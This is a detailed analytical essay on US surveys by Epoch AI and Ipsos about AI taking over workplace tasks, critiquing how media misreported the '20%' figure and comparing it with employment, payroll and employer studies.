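The 20% depends on how many tasks were on the list, because each of the ten gave people another chance to say yes. If Ipsos had asked only about data analysis, the figure would have been 7%, and a list of 20 tasks would probably have produced more than 20%. The people who make up the 20% named fewer than three tasks each on average. The shares for the top three tasks add up to 18.1%, and none of the other seven can exceed 5.3%, so all ten add up to at most about 55%, which is less than three times 20%.

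Data analysis may not be the most affected task. It leads reading documents by 1.4 points, and the margin of error for that gap would be about 1.6 points even if half of the people who reported the document task also reported data analysis.

The results for data analysis also seem to contradict each other. AI does most or all of the task for fewer than 7% of the workers who analyze data, yet 7.1% of all respondents said it now does most or all of the data analysis they used to delegate. Some people must have answered the two questions differently. For instance, a sales manager who used to ask a colleague for a set of charts every month might now get them from ChatGPT, but still do most of the other analysis personally. AI would then have taken over all of the analysis the manager used to delegate, but only a small part of the manager's data analysis overall.

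The words "or their team" make it hard to estimate how much work the 20% represents. If a team of five stops using a freelance designer, all five could truthfully report it, although only one freelancer has lost the work. But a company could also replace a contractor with AI without most of its employees knowing.

Epoch AI concludes that the results point to tasks moving between people and AI "rather than the wholesale automation of jobs". The results support the shift in tasks well, but they are weaker evidence against the automation of jobs, because Ipsos questioned the people who used to hand out the work and not the people who used to receive it. A coworker who no longer prepares the charts may have moved on to something else, but a contractor who prepared charts for a living may have lost most of their income. If that contractor had no other work in July, the survey would have excluded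 them, because it screened for employment.

### Time saved and time lost

Workers reported saving time on 37% of the tasks where AI did part of the work and on 53% of those where it did most or all of it. In both groups, they said 17% of tasks took longer than before. For the remaining tasks, about 46% of the first group and 30% of the second, they reported no change or gave no clear answer. Since partial help is much more common, the share of all AI-assisted tasks that took less time must be much closer to 37% than to 53%.

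All of these figures are shares of tasks, so someone who uses AI for six tasks counts six times, and saving five minutes counts as much as saving a day. The answers also rely on people's own sense of time, which is often wrong.

Several answers from one person tell a pollster less than the same number of answers from different people, because someone who finds AI quick for one task will often find it quick for others. If each worker reports on $m$ tasks and $\rho$ is the correlation between one worker's answers, the variance of the result is larger by a factor of roughly

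$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

If 300 workers report on three tasks each and the correlation is 0.3, the factor is 1.6, so the 900 answers are about as informative as 560 answers from separate people. Epoch AI allows for this by treating each respondent, rather than each task, as the unit when it calculates its ranges.

It gives three possible reasons why people save time more often when AI does more:

- **AI's larger share causes the saving.** If AI writes a whole report instead of one paragraph, the worker has less left to write.
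- **The wish to save time comes first.** Someone with a deadline in an hour may hand over the whole report, and would have found some way to spend less time on it in any case.
- **The tasks are different.** AI may be especially good at some tasks, such as copying figures from a standard form, so people let it do most of the work and also finish sooner.

A manager deciding whether staff should hand more work to AI needs to know which of these explanations is right, because only the first implies that telling people to hand over more would save time. Researchers could partly test the third by comparing people who do the same task, such as data analysis, but have AI do different amounts of it. Even this comparison wouldn't be clean, because "analyzing data" covers everything from adding up a column to building a forecast. Randomly assigning how much of a task AI does would be a much better test.

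The tasks that took longer are also hard to interpret. Working with AI can be slow, for example when a worker has to explain the same request repeatedly. But Epoch AI points out that people may also spend longer on a task because AI lets them do more of it or do it better. An analyst who used to check ten contracts a month and now checks 40 spends more time on contracts even though AI has helped.

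### How much people edit

Workers used 66% of AI outputs unchanged or with minor edits. Only 6% were unchanged, so about 60% had minor edits. Another 27% needed more extensive revision, and workers heavily reworked or mostly redid 5%. The 66%, 27% and 5% add up to 98%, which suggests that the 5% is separate from the 27%.

Ipsos asked about editing task by task, so the 66% is best read as the share of AI-assisted tasks for which people said they edited lightly or not at all. Although the word "outputs" suggests a count of documents, a worker who uses AI to produce 50 letters a week counts the same for that task as one who uses it to produce one letter a month.

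Epoch AI suggests that people find most outputs useful enough to keep, which seems right. It also warns that editing isn't a direct measure of quality, and it found no consistent relationship between how much people edited and whether they saved time. Someone might leave an internal memo unedited because nobody will read it closely or because they didn't notice its mistakes, and might rewrite a good letter to make it sound more like them.

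The 6% does help in interpreting the other results. Even when workers say AI now does "most or all" of a task, someone usually still changes at least a few words before using the output.

### Two different "one in five" figures

The March and July surveys both produced a figure of 20%, but the July figure does not necessarily confirm the March one.

| | March 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What people reported | AI now does parts of their job | AI now does most or all of at least one delegated task |
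| Who used to do the work | The respondent | A coworker or contractor |
| Base | Employed AI users (719) | Employed adults (1,103) |
| Tasks covered | Any part of the job | Ten named tasks |
| Minimum share done by AI | None given | Most of the task |

Someone can easily belong to one group and not the other. A shop owner who used to pay a freelancer for product descriptions and now gets them from ChatGPT would say yes to the July question but would have had no reason to say yes to the March one. An employee who always wrote their own reports and now has AI write them would say yes in March and no in July.

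The July figure therefore can't confirm the March one. It could have been the same even if everyone who said yes in March had misunderstood the question. The two figures match by coincidence, and they differ when calculated on the same base. As a share of all employed adults, the March result is an estimated 11%, compared with 20% in July.

Those two numbers don't show a nine-point rise either. AI use grew over those months, which may explain part of the difference. But in July Ipsos also named specific tasks, included work delegated by the respondent's team, and also asked people who didn't use AI themselves. Each of these changes could have raised the figure, and neither survey shows by how much.

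A third "one in five" figure could add to the confusion. In its report on the March survey, Epoch AI mentions a Pew Research Center finding from October 2025 that roughly one in five US workers used AI on the job. That figure covers any use of AI at work, and Epoch AI notes that it isn't directly comparable with its own survey.

### The monthly tracker

In October, Epoch AI and Ipsos began a monthly tracker, which is supposed to repeat the same core questions in every wave. They interviewed 2,015 adults on October 9–11 about their use of AI and their feelings about it. As of late November, *AI adoption and use*, Epoch AI's list of its research on the subject, did not include a later wave. It did include Ipsos polls from June and September, but those were about whether people had experienced cyber incidents, so they can't fill in the months between March and October.

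The tracker is part of an omnibus, a survey in which several clients can buy space for their questions. Besides the switch from "past week" to "past 7 days", Epoch AI made two changes that affect comparisons with its earlier polls:

- The highest answer for days of use is now "5 or more days".
- One overall question about who paid for AI used at work replaces a separate question for each service.

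The change to the number of days causes the biggest problem. Edelman had tracked near-daily use by counting people who used AI on at least six days a week. An office worker who uses AI only from Monday to Friday wouldn't count in that series, but would give the highest answer in October. The October answers group such people with those who use AI every day, so they can't be used to continue the series.

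Respondents also now get definitions, including one of "work" as anything done to earn money, such as freelance jobs or running an informal business. But Ipsos takes employment status from its panel profiles, so a retired person who sells furniture online could be working by Epoch AI's definition and still not see the questions for employed people.

None of these changes concerns task replacement or task creation, and the written documentation doesn't state whether the tracker includes the March questions about them, so a monthly series for the 20% and 15% figures may not exist. To extend those figures, a reader would first have to find the March wording among the October questions for employed people, then check that Ipsos again asked those who had used AI that week.

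### What a comparison over time needs

To be comparable, two waves need at least the same question, answer options and base. Pew Research Center's *The share of Americans who say they use ChatGPT* uses a dotted line to mark where the question changed, which is a good way to handle a break in a series. Until 2025, Pew asked only people who had heard of ChatGPT whether they had ever used it, while in 2026 the question also covered other chatbots. A chart that joined the March and October results for days of use would need at least a mark like this.

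The difference also has to be larger than chance would normally produce. For two separate samples, the margin of error for the change is

$$z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}_1(1-\hat{p}_1)}{n_1}+\frac{\hat{p}_2(1-\hat{p}_2)}{n_2}}$$

If the share of employed AI users reporting task replacement rose from 20% to 24% between two waves, with 719 such users in each, the margin of error on the change would be about 4.3 points at 95% confidence, so the rise could be due to chance. A rise to 25% would just exceed the margin.

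Epoch AI's analysis of Claude's users shows that such a result can depend on the choice of test, even when the waves are only weeks apart. Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the log-odds of using Claude, $\ln\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)$, a scale that keeps the estimated share between 0% and 100%. The p-value of 0.0448, just under the usual limit of 0.05, came from a one-sided test, which can detect only a rise. A two-sided test, which allows for a change in either direction, would have given about 0.09.

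Even a series with identical questions could mislead, because the group of AI users keeps changing. In March, an estimated 56% of employed adults had used AI that week, and 20% of those users, or 11% of all employed adults, reported task replacement. If the share using AI rose to 70%, mostly through light users, and 18% of this larger group reported task replacement, the published figure would fall from 20% to 18%, while the share of all employed adults reporting it would rise from 11% to nearly 13%. Asking every employed person, as Ipsos did in July, avoids this problem.

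A flat result would also be hard to interpret. Someone who handed one task to AI in March and three more by October would say yes both times. People who start a job in which AI already does some of the work never "used to do" that part themselves. As they replace employees who did, the share saying yes could fall without anyone taking work back from AI.

Ipsos has a standing panel, so it could solve part of this by asking the same people the March questions again. If 10% of the 719 changed from no to yes and 5% changed from yes to no, the five-point rise would have a margin of error of only about 2.8 points, because each person's second answer is compared with their first. Asking how many hours the tasks take would also show whether people who said yes both times had handed more work to AI.

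## How the finding was reported and interpreted

Epoch AI's April report gives only the results for work users, so it lists 27% and 21% where NBC reported 20% and 15%. The full results are in a separate data explorer.

This is probably why outlets that followed NBC mostly wrote that 20% of full-time workers had lost tasks to AI, while those that worked from Epoch AI's report wrote 27% and tended to describe more clearly which workers the percentage was based on.

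### From employed AI users to full-time workers

Ipsos's press release gave the 20% as a share of "employed AI users", while NBC gave it as a share of full-time workers. Adding "full-time" probably made little difference, but dropping "AI users" made the share of employed adults look like 20%, when it was an estimated 11%.

Readers of the later stories could hardly have known that Ipsos put the question about losing tasks to AI to only 719 people, all of whom had used AI in the past week. Wilkins wrote in Futurism that the poll surveyed 2,000 adults, that about half of them had used AI in the past week, and that 20% "among full-time workers" had lost tasks to it. This reads as if Ipsos had asked every full-time worker among the 2,000.

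The British trade publication HRreview also used the phrase "full-time workers". Its headline, *One in five workers say AI has replaced parts of their job*, also leaves out the country, so a British manager could easily take it as a finding about British workers.

Ipsos worded the finding correctly, but McCann (2026) repeated the "full-time workers" error in *Study Finds 1 in 5 Workers Say AI Has Replaced Part* on May 29, more than six weeks after the Ipsos release, and called the data new. The interviews were 12 weeks old by then, and AI use had grown a lot over the spring.

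McCann also wrote that the survey points to efficiencies, but that people use AI for light tasks. The claim about light tasks has some support, since 62% of AI users did no more than one or two quick tasks on their busiest day. The March survey had no question about time saved or output, so it provides no evidence of efficiencies.

### From parts of a job to whole jobs

The reformatted copy of NBC's story is headlined "AI has replaced work for 20% of full-time employees in the U.S". Wilkins's headline is nearly the same but ends in "20 Percent of Jobs".

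The headline's error is smaller than it looks. If 20% of workers have handed over some of their work, then AI has replaced some work in about 20% of jobs, and the headline can be read that way. But many people will read it as saying that AI has replaced 20% of jobs, and those who see only the headline will miss the article's reference to "parts of their job" and the picture caption's reference to "workplace tasks".

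AINewsWire's *Survey Says AI Has Replaced 20% of Full-Time Roles in the US* (2026) misstates the finding in its headline. The US has roughly 130 million full-time workers, so a fifth of their roles would be about 26 million jobs. The survey could not have found this, because everyone who answered the question still had a job. Here too, the text is more accurate than the headline, referring only to "certain aspects of their work". The item then discusses a company called AI Maverick Intel, and the website that carried it has a disclaimer saying it doesn't guarantee the content.

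A sociologist's poll of 1,250 employed adults asked about jobs rather than tasks. Fortune's *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026) reports that about 3% of workers had lost a job to AI between 2023 and 2026, while 6% had found a role created by AI and 9% had got a promotion linked to it. The poll missed anyone still out of work, so it may understate the losses. It shows how much answers about jobs can differ from answers about tasks, though it was not a comment on the Epoch AI survey.

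Some accounts also presented respondents' reports as fact. Ipsos wrote that people "report" that AI handles their old tasks, but the NBC and Futurism headlines left out that qualification. So did the summary of Epoch AI's own report, which says AI "has replaced existing tasks" for 27% of work users, although the body of the report has "27% said". Journalists often read the summary first, so Epoch AI shares some of the blame for the headlines.

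| Version | Who the 20% describes | What AI did | Presented as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos, press release | Employed AI users | Handles tasks they used to do | What people report |
| NBC News, headline in the copy | Full-time employees | Replaced work | Fact |
| HRreview, headline | Workers | Replaced parts of their job | What people say |
| Wilkins, headline | Jobs | Replaced work | Research finding |
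| AINewsWire, headline | Full-time roles | Replaced the roles | Survey finding |

### Stories that used the 27%

The Washington Informer applied the 27% figure to "workers who rely on AI for job-related tasks", which is close to the correct base. But it also reported that the replaced duties included routine processes such as summarizing documents, which Epoch AI had offered only as an example, not as a survey result. It also wrote that employees increasingly rely on AI for core job functions, though a single survey can't show an increase and Ipsos didn't ask which functions were core.

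The radio station 106.3 The Fox covered the finding better than most of the larger outlets. Its story, *Has AI Started Doing Part of Your Job Yet?*, opens by limiting the result to Americans "who use artificial intelligence at work" and reports that 68% of them said AI had not replaced any of their tasks. Few stories mentioned the people who said no, though they were a large majority in every version of the result.

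The station wrongly described a nearly even split between people who use AI primarily for work and people who use it for personal tasks. The split is nearly even only if the work group includes people who used AI about equally for both, as it does in Epoch AI's report.

The station's page links to a story on the website of KXAN, a Texas television station. The story's web address contains "20 percent say AI has taken over parts of their job", so a reader who followed the link would have seen both figures with no explanation of the difference.

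Supercar Blondie's *Research finds AI has already automated job tasks* gives the wrong base for both figures it reports. The headline refers to "one in five US workers", and the text to 27% "of those who used AI". Of the 1,032 AI users in the survey, about 144 (14%) reported that AI had taken over some of their tasks. The rest said it hadn't, weren't sure or weren't asked because they had no job.

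NBC had quoted Nicolas Miailhe of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, an international initiative on AI policy. Futurism called him "Nichols" and his organization the "Global Policy on Artificial Intelligence". Supercar Blondie's article has the same two mistakes, so it probably took the quotation from Futurism. That would put it at least two steps from NBC and three from the survey. All five articles with the same figure go back to one question that 719 people answered, so they are not independent confirmations.

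### The figure for AI agents

NBC also reported that 8% of Americans had used an AI agent in the past week. Renan Araujo, who works on AI policy, described this as "one in 12 Americans".

The 9% in the Ipsos topline is the share of AI users who had ever used one. Epoch AI's figure may be 8% because Epoch AI removed some invalid responses. Removing only a few could be enough to change the rounded percentage.

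The base had changed from AI users to all Americans, and the time frame from "ever" to "in the past week". AI users were half of all adults, so 9% of them is about 4.5% of adults, or one in 22. The country has roughly 270 million adults, so one in 12 would be more than 22 million people, and one in 22 would be about 12 million.

Even one in 22 needs some care, because it means different things for the two periods:

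- **Past week:** It is the most the survey allows. Anyone who had used an agent that week should have counted as an AI user, and some of the 9% had surely used one only in earlier months.
- **Ever:** It is a minimum. Some adults who hadn't used AI that week must have tried an agent before, and Ipsos didn't ask them.

It seems very unlikely that one in 12 adults has ever tried an agent. Nearly 8% of the adults who had not used AI that week would need to have tried one, almost the same share as among adults who had used AI that week.

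The mistake with the agent figure is largely the same as the one with the 20% figure. Leaving out the condition that the person had used AI in the past week made both results nearly twice as large. The agent figure also refers to the wrong period.

### What commentators concluded

Miailhe drew the strongest conclusion, telling NBC that if one in five workers say AI is replacing parts of their job, "we can start talking about labor market restructuring happening ...". He added that replacement seemed to be outpacing augmentation and that governments probably have less time to shape the change than most of them realize.

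His first point starts from a figure with the wrong base, but correcting it doesn't refute his argument. One in nine employed adults would still be a lot of people for a kind of tool that most of the public first encountered in late 2022. The bigger problem is that he draws a conclusion about the labor market from answers about tasks. Restructuring the labor market would mean changing which jobs exist, whom employers hire and what they pay. Workers' answers about parts of the jobs they still have are compatible with such changes but are weak evidence for them.

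On his second point, more people did report task replacement than task creation, and the gap is probably too large to be due to chance. But "outpacing" is a claim about speed, which one survey can't measure. The survey also counted people, not the amount of work they handed over or took on. The warning to governments is a political judgment that may well be right, but the survey doesn't show how long governments have.

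Miailhe hedged with "seems", but HRreview wrote without a hedge that automation "is currently outpacing task creation". Wilkins also hedged but made a different claim, writing that the results suggest displacement is outpacing augmentation. Wilkins defined displacement as AI leaving less work available for humans, but Ipsos did not ask about available work.

Caroline Falkman Olsson, who led the research at Epoch AI, stayed much closer to the data. McCann quotes her as saying that "we do see augmentation and automation effects" in people's reports of their AI use. She also told NBC that the subject needs more detailed research. The survey supports these statements as long as they are about AI users. The July survey of named tasks was a step toward the detail she wanted.

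Unlike Epoch AI's August report, the April report does not caution that workers can lose tasks without losing their jobs. That caution might not have prevented the headlines about jobs and roles, but it would have given careful journalists something to quote.

Wilkins doubted that AI was doing the work well. He called workplace AI error-prone and wrote that Amazon's drive to replace workers was slowing productivity. He pointed out that Klarna, a financial technology company, had to bring people back after an 11-month experiment with automation. He also cited the AI critic Gary Marcus, who argues that the math on AI-driven unemployment doesn't add up.

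These doubts come from outside the survey and don't contradict it. Someone who hands a task to AI and gets worse results would still truthfully answer yes. The doubts matter more for whether the changes will last, because employers may return work that AI does badly to people, as Klarna did.

Wilkins's weakest claim is the closing one, that a growing consensus of experts thinks AI doesn't match human productivity. Wilkins cites only two companies and one well-known critic, which is not a consensus, and AI has become much more capable since April. The July respondents also kept about two thirds of AI outputs with few or no edits.

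The article also cites a separate survey of economists by researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and several universities. Wilkins says it shows that economists are revising their models to allow for a serious shake-up of the labor market. The only outside expert he quotes on the Epoch AI survey is Miailhe, whose field is policy. A labor economist would probably have asked how much work the 20% had handed over, and a survey researcher would have asked which respondents were shown the question.

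### Reporting a figure like this

A journalist could have avoided nearly all of these errors with a few checks against the topline:

1. Find the base note above the question and put the whole base into the sentence, including any condition about AI use.
2. Give the number of people in that base. "A survey of 2,000 adults" makes a result from 719 of them look more precise than it is.
3. Check the period in the question, especially whether it was "ever" or "in the past week".
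4. Keep "parts of their job" in the headline as well as in the text, and keep "say".
5. Leave out "increasingly" and "outpacing" unless there are at least two comparable waves.
6. If another outlet has a different percentage, compare the bases before choosing one or using both.

With only a few changes, NBC's headline would match the survey: "One in five employed Americans who used AI in the past week say it now does parts of their job." A shorter version, "One in five employed AI users say AI does parts of their job," is also accurate. The equivalent headline for agents would be "One in 11 AI users say they have ever tried an AI agent."

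## Testing the finding against other evidence on AI and jobs

Miailhe's claim that AI is restructuring the labor market is about jobs, but Ipsos asked only about tasks. Other researchers have looked for effects on jobs, and most of their findings are compatible with the March survey, because AI can take over part of many jobs without changing the number of jobs much.

### From a lost task to a lost job

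Suppose a translation agency has ten translators, and an AI service starts writing their first drafts. The number of translators it needs then depends on how much time the drafts save and how much more translation customers order:

$$\text{translators needed} = 10 \times (1-s)(1+d)$$

Here $s$ is the share of time saved on each document and $d$ is the growth in orders. The table uses invented values for both.

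| Time saved per document | Orders unchanged | Orders up 25% | Orders doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 translators | 11.25 | 18 |
| 20% | 8 | 10 | 16 |
| 50% | 5 | 6.25 | 10 |

If orders don't change, the agency needs fewer translators when AI saves time. If AI saves 20% of the time, orders have to grow by 25% to keep all ten busy, and if it saves half, orders have to double. In general, if AI saves a share $s$ of the time, orders have to grow by $s/(1-s)$ for the agency to keep its staff.

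Orders are most likely to grow if the agency lowers its prices. Say that translators' pay is its only cost, that the AI service is free and that customers get the whole saving. Everything customers spend then pays for translators' hours, so the agency needs more translators if customers spend more in total at the lower price, and fewer if they spend less. Economists describe this with the elasticity of demand, $\varepsilon$, which is roughly the percentage by which orders rise when the price falls by 1%. If it is the same at every price, employment changes by a factor of

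$$(1-s)^{1-\varepsilon}$$

If translating takes 20% less time, there is work for about nine translators at an elasticity of 0.5, ten at 1, and about eleven at 1.5.

A real agency has other options. It could keep its prices and take the saving as profit, in which case orders wouldn't grow. It could also let the translators spend longer on checking, much as most chatbot users in Denmark moved the time they saved to other tasks. And if it needs fewer people, it may choose not to replace the next translator who leaves instead of laying anyone off.

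In every cell of the table, the original translators who still work at the agency would tell Ipsos that AI now does part of their job. AI can take over tasks whether the agency halves its staff or nearly doubles it, so the 20% alone doesn't show whether employment is rising or falling.

### Worker surveys

In August, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis published a paper by Bick and colleagues with the most detailed survey of workers' tasks. In four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026, the researchers showed each worker the ten most important tasks for their occupation, then asked which ones the worker did and, of those, which ones AI regularly helped with. Together, the rounds cover about 13,900 employed people aged 18 to 64, who did an average of 4.7 of the ten tasks.

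Bick and colleagues call AI adoption "widespread but shallow". More than 80% of occupations have at least a fifth of their workers using AI, but only 40% have at least half. Adoption is even lower for individual tasks. The share of people doing a task who use AI for it exceeds half in fewer than 3% of tasks, and exceeds 70% in none.

AI use at work varies widely by occupation. About 87% of computer and information research scientists use it, compared with 8% of receptionists and 5% of animal caretakers.

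A simple formula in the paper shows why shallow adoption limits the effect on the economy. The gain in productivity is

$$\sum_t \omega_t\, a_t\, g_t$$

where $\omega_t$ is the share of all work that task $t$ accounts for, $a_t$ is the share of people doing the task who use AI for it, and $g_t$ is how much more productive AI makes them. Take a task that makes up 2% of all work. If half the people who do it use AI and become 30% more productive, output rises by 0.3%. (Again, the numbers are invented.) An employer with ten people doing that task also can't easily cut a job if only five of them work faster.

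Given these results, the estimate that 11% of employed adults had handed part of their job to AI looks plausible, since it is well below the 45% who use AI for their job at all. The results can't confirm the estimate, because Bick and colleagues asked what AI helps with, and AI can help with a task without taking it over.

Their respondents also come from an online panel that people join themselves, though the sample matches government surveys on earnings, hours worked and other traits that they didn't use to select it. For at least one task, their result is close to what Ipsos found with a randomly recruited panel. About 60% of their respondents who design integrated computer systems use AI for it, while Ipsos found 57% in July for designing systems or software.

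People who already use AI will probably use it for more tasks. Bick and colleagues found that people who use AI for one task tend to take it up for others, which they think may be because users have to learn how to use it only once. AI could therefore take over many more tasks without gaining many new users.

The Census Bureau also asked workers about AI in a March household survey. About 55% had used it for at least one of 11 work tasks, according to Route Fifty's *AI is already on the job, and Census is keeping count* (2026). That is higher than the 45% in the St. Louis Fed paper two months later, most likely because the Census Bureau named specific tasks.

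None of these surveys asked whether anyone had lost a job. The YouGov survey in Fortune did, and 6% of workers said they had gotten a job created by AI since 2023, while 3% said they had lost a job to AI.

Because the survey left out unemployed people, this comparison is too favorable to AI, but probably not by enough to make job losses outnumber new jobs. The unemployment rate was 4.1% in July. If three in ten unemployed people had lost a job to AI, the share of the whole labor force who had done so would be about 4%. For losses to equal the new jobs, about 70% of the unemployed would need to have lost a job to AI. This calculation also leaves out people who have given up looking for work.

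A bigger problem is that a few careless answers can distort a figure as small as 3% in an opt-in panel. About 38 of the 1,250 respondents said yes, and if 12 of them did so carelessly, nearly a third of the result would be error. People also often don't know why they lost a job, and an employer may have several reasons or give a false one.

### Employer surveys

Employers know more than their staff about why they hire and fire people, but less about their staff's daily work. The best survey of employers is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. The bureau samples about 1.2 million businesses and surveys each one every 12 weeks.

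Between December 2025 and May 2026, 17% to 20% of businesses had used AI in the past two weeks, and 20% to 23% expected to be using it within the next six months, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Charts that go back further need a break in November 2025 because the question changed then. It previously covered AI used "in producing goods or services" and now covers AI used in any business function, which includes a lot more office work.

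For about three months that winter, the Census Bureau added questions about tasks and staffing, and about 117,000 businesses answered. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, found that 66% of the businesses using AI used it only to augment tasks, so at most 34% had used it to replace any. Of those that had replaced tasks, 71% had replaced only a small number, so at most about 10% of AI-using businesses (29% of 34%) had replaced more than that.

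Job cuts were rarer still. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* puts AI-related decreases in employment at 2% of firms.

Most businesses using AI reported no task replacement, as did most employed AI users in the March survey. The percentages aren't comparable, because a firm with 500 employees counts as replacing tasks whether AI has changed one person's work or everyone's.

Employers may also be missing much of their workers' AI use. In the Census results, businesses where workers use AI for tasks account for 41% of employment. But 45% of workers told Bick and colleagues in May that they use AI for their job. The Census figure should be at least as high, because it counts everyone at a business with at least one AI user. Some of the gap comes from timing, since AI use was growing, and some from coverage, since the Census survey includes only private businesses with employees. I suspect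 that managers who fill in the survey also often don't know when workers use AI on their own, such as by drafting emails with a free ChatGPT account.

The most useful result for judging the March survey is that workers' use of AI for their own tasks had no significant link to job cuts once Bonney and colleagues accounted for how many business functions used AI and how much firms had invested in changing their operations for it. Firms with more of either were more likely to report a decrease in employment.

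This is only a correlation, and the firms that answered may not be typical, since only about 10% responded. But it suggests that the March survey was poorly suited to detecting job losses, because Ipsos asked people about AI services that they mostly used themselves. Job cuts seem to go with AI that a company builds into its marketing or IT, which its employees may never open.

### Employment records

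Studies of employment records compare employment in occupations with high and low "exposure", meaning how many of their tasks AI could do. These studies don't depend on anyone's opinion of what AI has done.

The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research center, looked at the mix of occupations across the whole labor market. If AI were automating jobs at scale, the share of people in the jobs most at risk should shrink. That share did not shrink in the 33 months after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, and in an article for Brookings the Lab's researchers described the labor market as broadly stable. The Lab's analysis of October 14, 2026 again found no clear link between AI and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). This second result came more than a year after the first, which could have been too early to show an effect.

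In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) agree about the labor market as a whole. They used records up to June 2026 from the payroll company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. Employment at the firms in their sample had grown about 6% since November 2022, and about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

They did find a large difference among workers aged 22 to 25. Employment fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three fifths. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier the gap was 15%. Older workers in the same occupations had no comparable gap.

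This doesn't contradict the Budget Lab, because people aged 22 to 25 are a small part of the workforce and a steep fall in their employment can have little effect on the total. Atkinson and Yamco (2026) of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas found the same pattern in *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*. Employment declines were associated with AI exposure only among younger workers, and they concluded that the effect on overall unemployment was slight.

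The gap for young workers comes mainly from employers hiring fewer of them, which the March survey could hardly have detected. For example, a senior analyst might now use ChatGPT to make charts that a new graduate would once have made. The analyst never made those charts, so they would correctly answer no to Ipsos's March question. The graduate who wasn't hired is either out of work, and so not asked, or answering about some other job. The July question about work that used to go to coworkers comes closer to detecting this effect, but it still misses positions that a company never filled.

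Whether AI caused the gap is less certain. Brynjolfsson and colleagues present it as a description and not a causal estimate, and they list several problems with it themselves:

- Exposed and less exposed occupations were already diverging at times before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic.
- The gap shrinks when they control for the education that each occupation requires.
- It is larger in the ADP sample, which has too many big firms and exposed occupations, than in national surveys.

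Timing is a problem for the wider research too. According to a Brookings review, job postings in occupations exposed to AI began to fall in 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and some economists think rising interest rates fit the dates better than AI does. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening into 2026, long after interest rates had peaked. That seems to me the best argument that AI is at least part of the cause.

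They also found the declines mainly in occupations where people use AI to automate work, while employment was flat or rising where AI mostly complements it. This would strongly support a causal link, but it relies on a classification of what people ask the chatbot Claude to do. Bick and colleagues found that task measures from Claude, ChatGPT and Copilot conversations correlate weakly with one another and with their own survey, always below 0.4. The 19% is instead based on ratings of what AI could do, which have the weakness that clerical jobs score high on them but have relatively little actual AI use.

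### Studies that seem to disagree about young workers and pay

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used government survey data for June, July and August 2026 and found that unemployment among recent graduates hadn't jumped compared with earlier summers, or risen significantly compared with older graduates or young people without a degree. One might expect a rise if employers are hiring fewer young people into exposed jobs. Counting people who wanted a job but weren't officially unemployed added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but there was still no significant rise.

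Both results can be right, because they measure different things. A graduate who can't find work as a programmer and takes a job in a hotel lowers employment in an exposed occupation without raising unemployment. The hotel job may pay less and make no use of the degree, so a flat unemployment rate doesn't prove that graduates are doing fine. The results also cover different populations, since many people aged 22 to 25 don't have a degree.

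The conflict over pay is harder to explain. Apollo (2026), an investment firm, compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 and found that real wage growth in highly exposed ones fell by 6.7% after 2023, but found no detectable effect on employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a change in employment but not in base pay. Some of the difference may come from which workers each study covered, because Apollo's effect was largest for the lowest earners, while the ADP study covers only full-time employees. Apollo also measured exposure from Claude conversations, which has the problems that Bick and colleagues describe. I would put more weight on the payroll records, but I wouldn't rule out an effect on wages.

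There is also evidence that AI can raise employment, as in the right-hand columns of the translators' table. Johnston and Makridis (2026), in *AI, Output, and Employment*, found that employment rose by 4% for each standard deviation of exposure where AI probably needs a person to work with it. They found no significant effect where AI can do tasks independently. Output rose by 7%, but workers' share of income appears to have fallen.

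Estimates based on shortfalls in hiring are much larger. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November report that puts the number of US white-collar jobs 1.5 million below where it would be if the growth of 2005 to 2019 had continued. The report's researchers write that the gap comes from employers not hiring rather than from layoffs, which fits the payroll study. They also caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may account for some of the gap. The figure depends on the assumption that a 14-year trend would have continued, so it is best read as a loose upper limit on AI's effect.

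In a March note, the Federal Reserve (2026) found no significant overall effect of AI on job postings. According to the note, AI may have badly hurt some occupations, but if so, firms made up for it by advertising other jobs.

### Goldman Sachs's 16,000 jobs a month

In the same week in April as the Epoch AI survey, news outlets reported a Goldman Sachs estimate that the US was losing 16,000 jobs a month to AI. The survey and the estimate used different data and methods, though their results seemed to support each other.

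Elsie Peng, an economist at the bank, took a score for how easily AI could displace workers in each occupation and combined it with an index, developed by International Monetary Fund economists, of how far AI complements them. Customer service representatives and interior designers are both exposed to AI, but designers score higher for what Goldman calls augmentation because they have to visit sites and handle unstructured work. Peng then used a regression to estimate how these scores related to employment.

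Lichtenberg's *AI is cutting 16,000 U.S. jobs a month* (2026) reports that, over the past year, AI eliminated about 25,000 jobs a month through substitution and added 9,000 through augmentation, a net loss of about 16,000 a month. Goldman Sachs' *The Jobs AI Is Likely to Boost* (2026) adds that this raised the unemployment rate by 0.1 percentage points.

The job loss is a regression estimate, not a direct count. If something other than AI reduced the hiring of bill collectors but not of judges, the estimate could easily include that drop as an effect of AI. Peng thinks the true loss was probably smaller, because the estimate doesn't fully capture hiring to build data centers or the extra demand from higher productivity and incomes.

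Goldman's 25,000 and 9,000 aren't directly comparable with the survey's 20% and 15%, though both pairs seem to compare what AI takes with what it adds. Goldman's gains are jobs in occupations where AI helps people, while the survey's 15% are people with new tasks. An occupation could gain jobs without anyone in it taking on new tasks.

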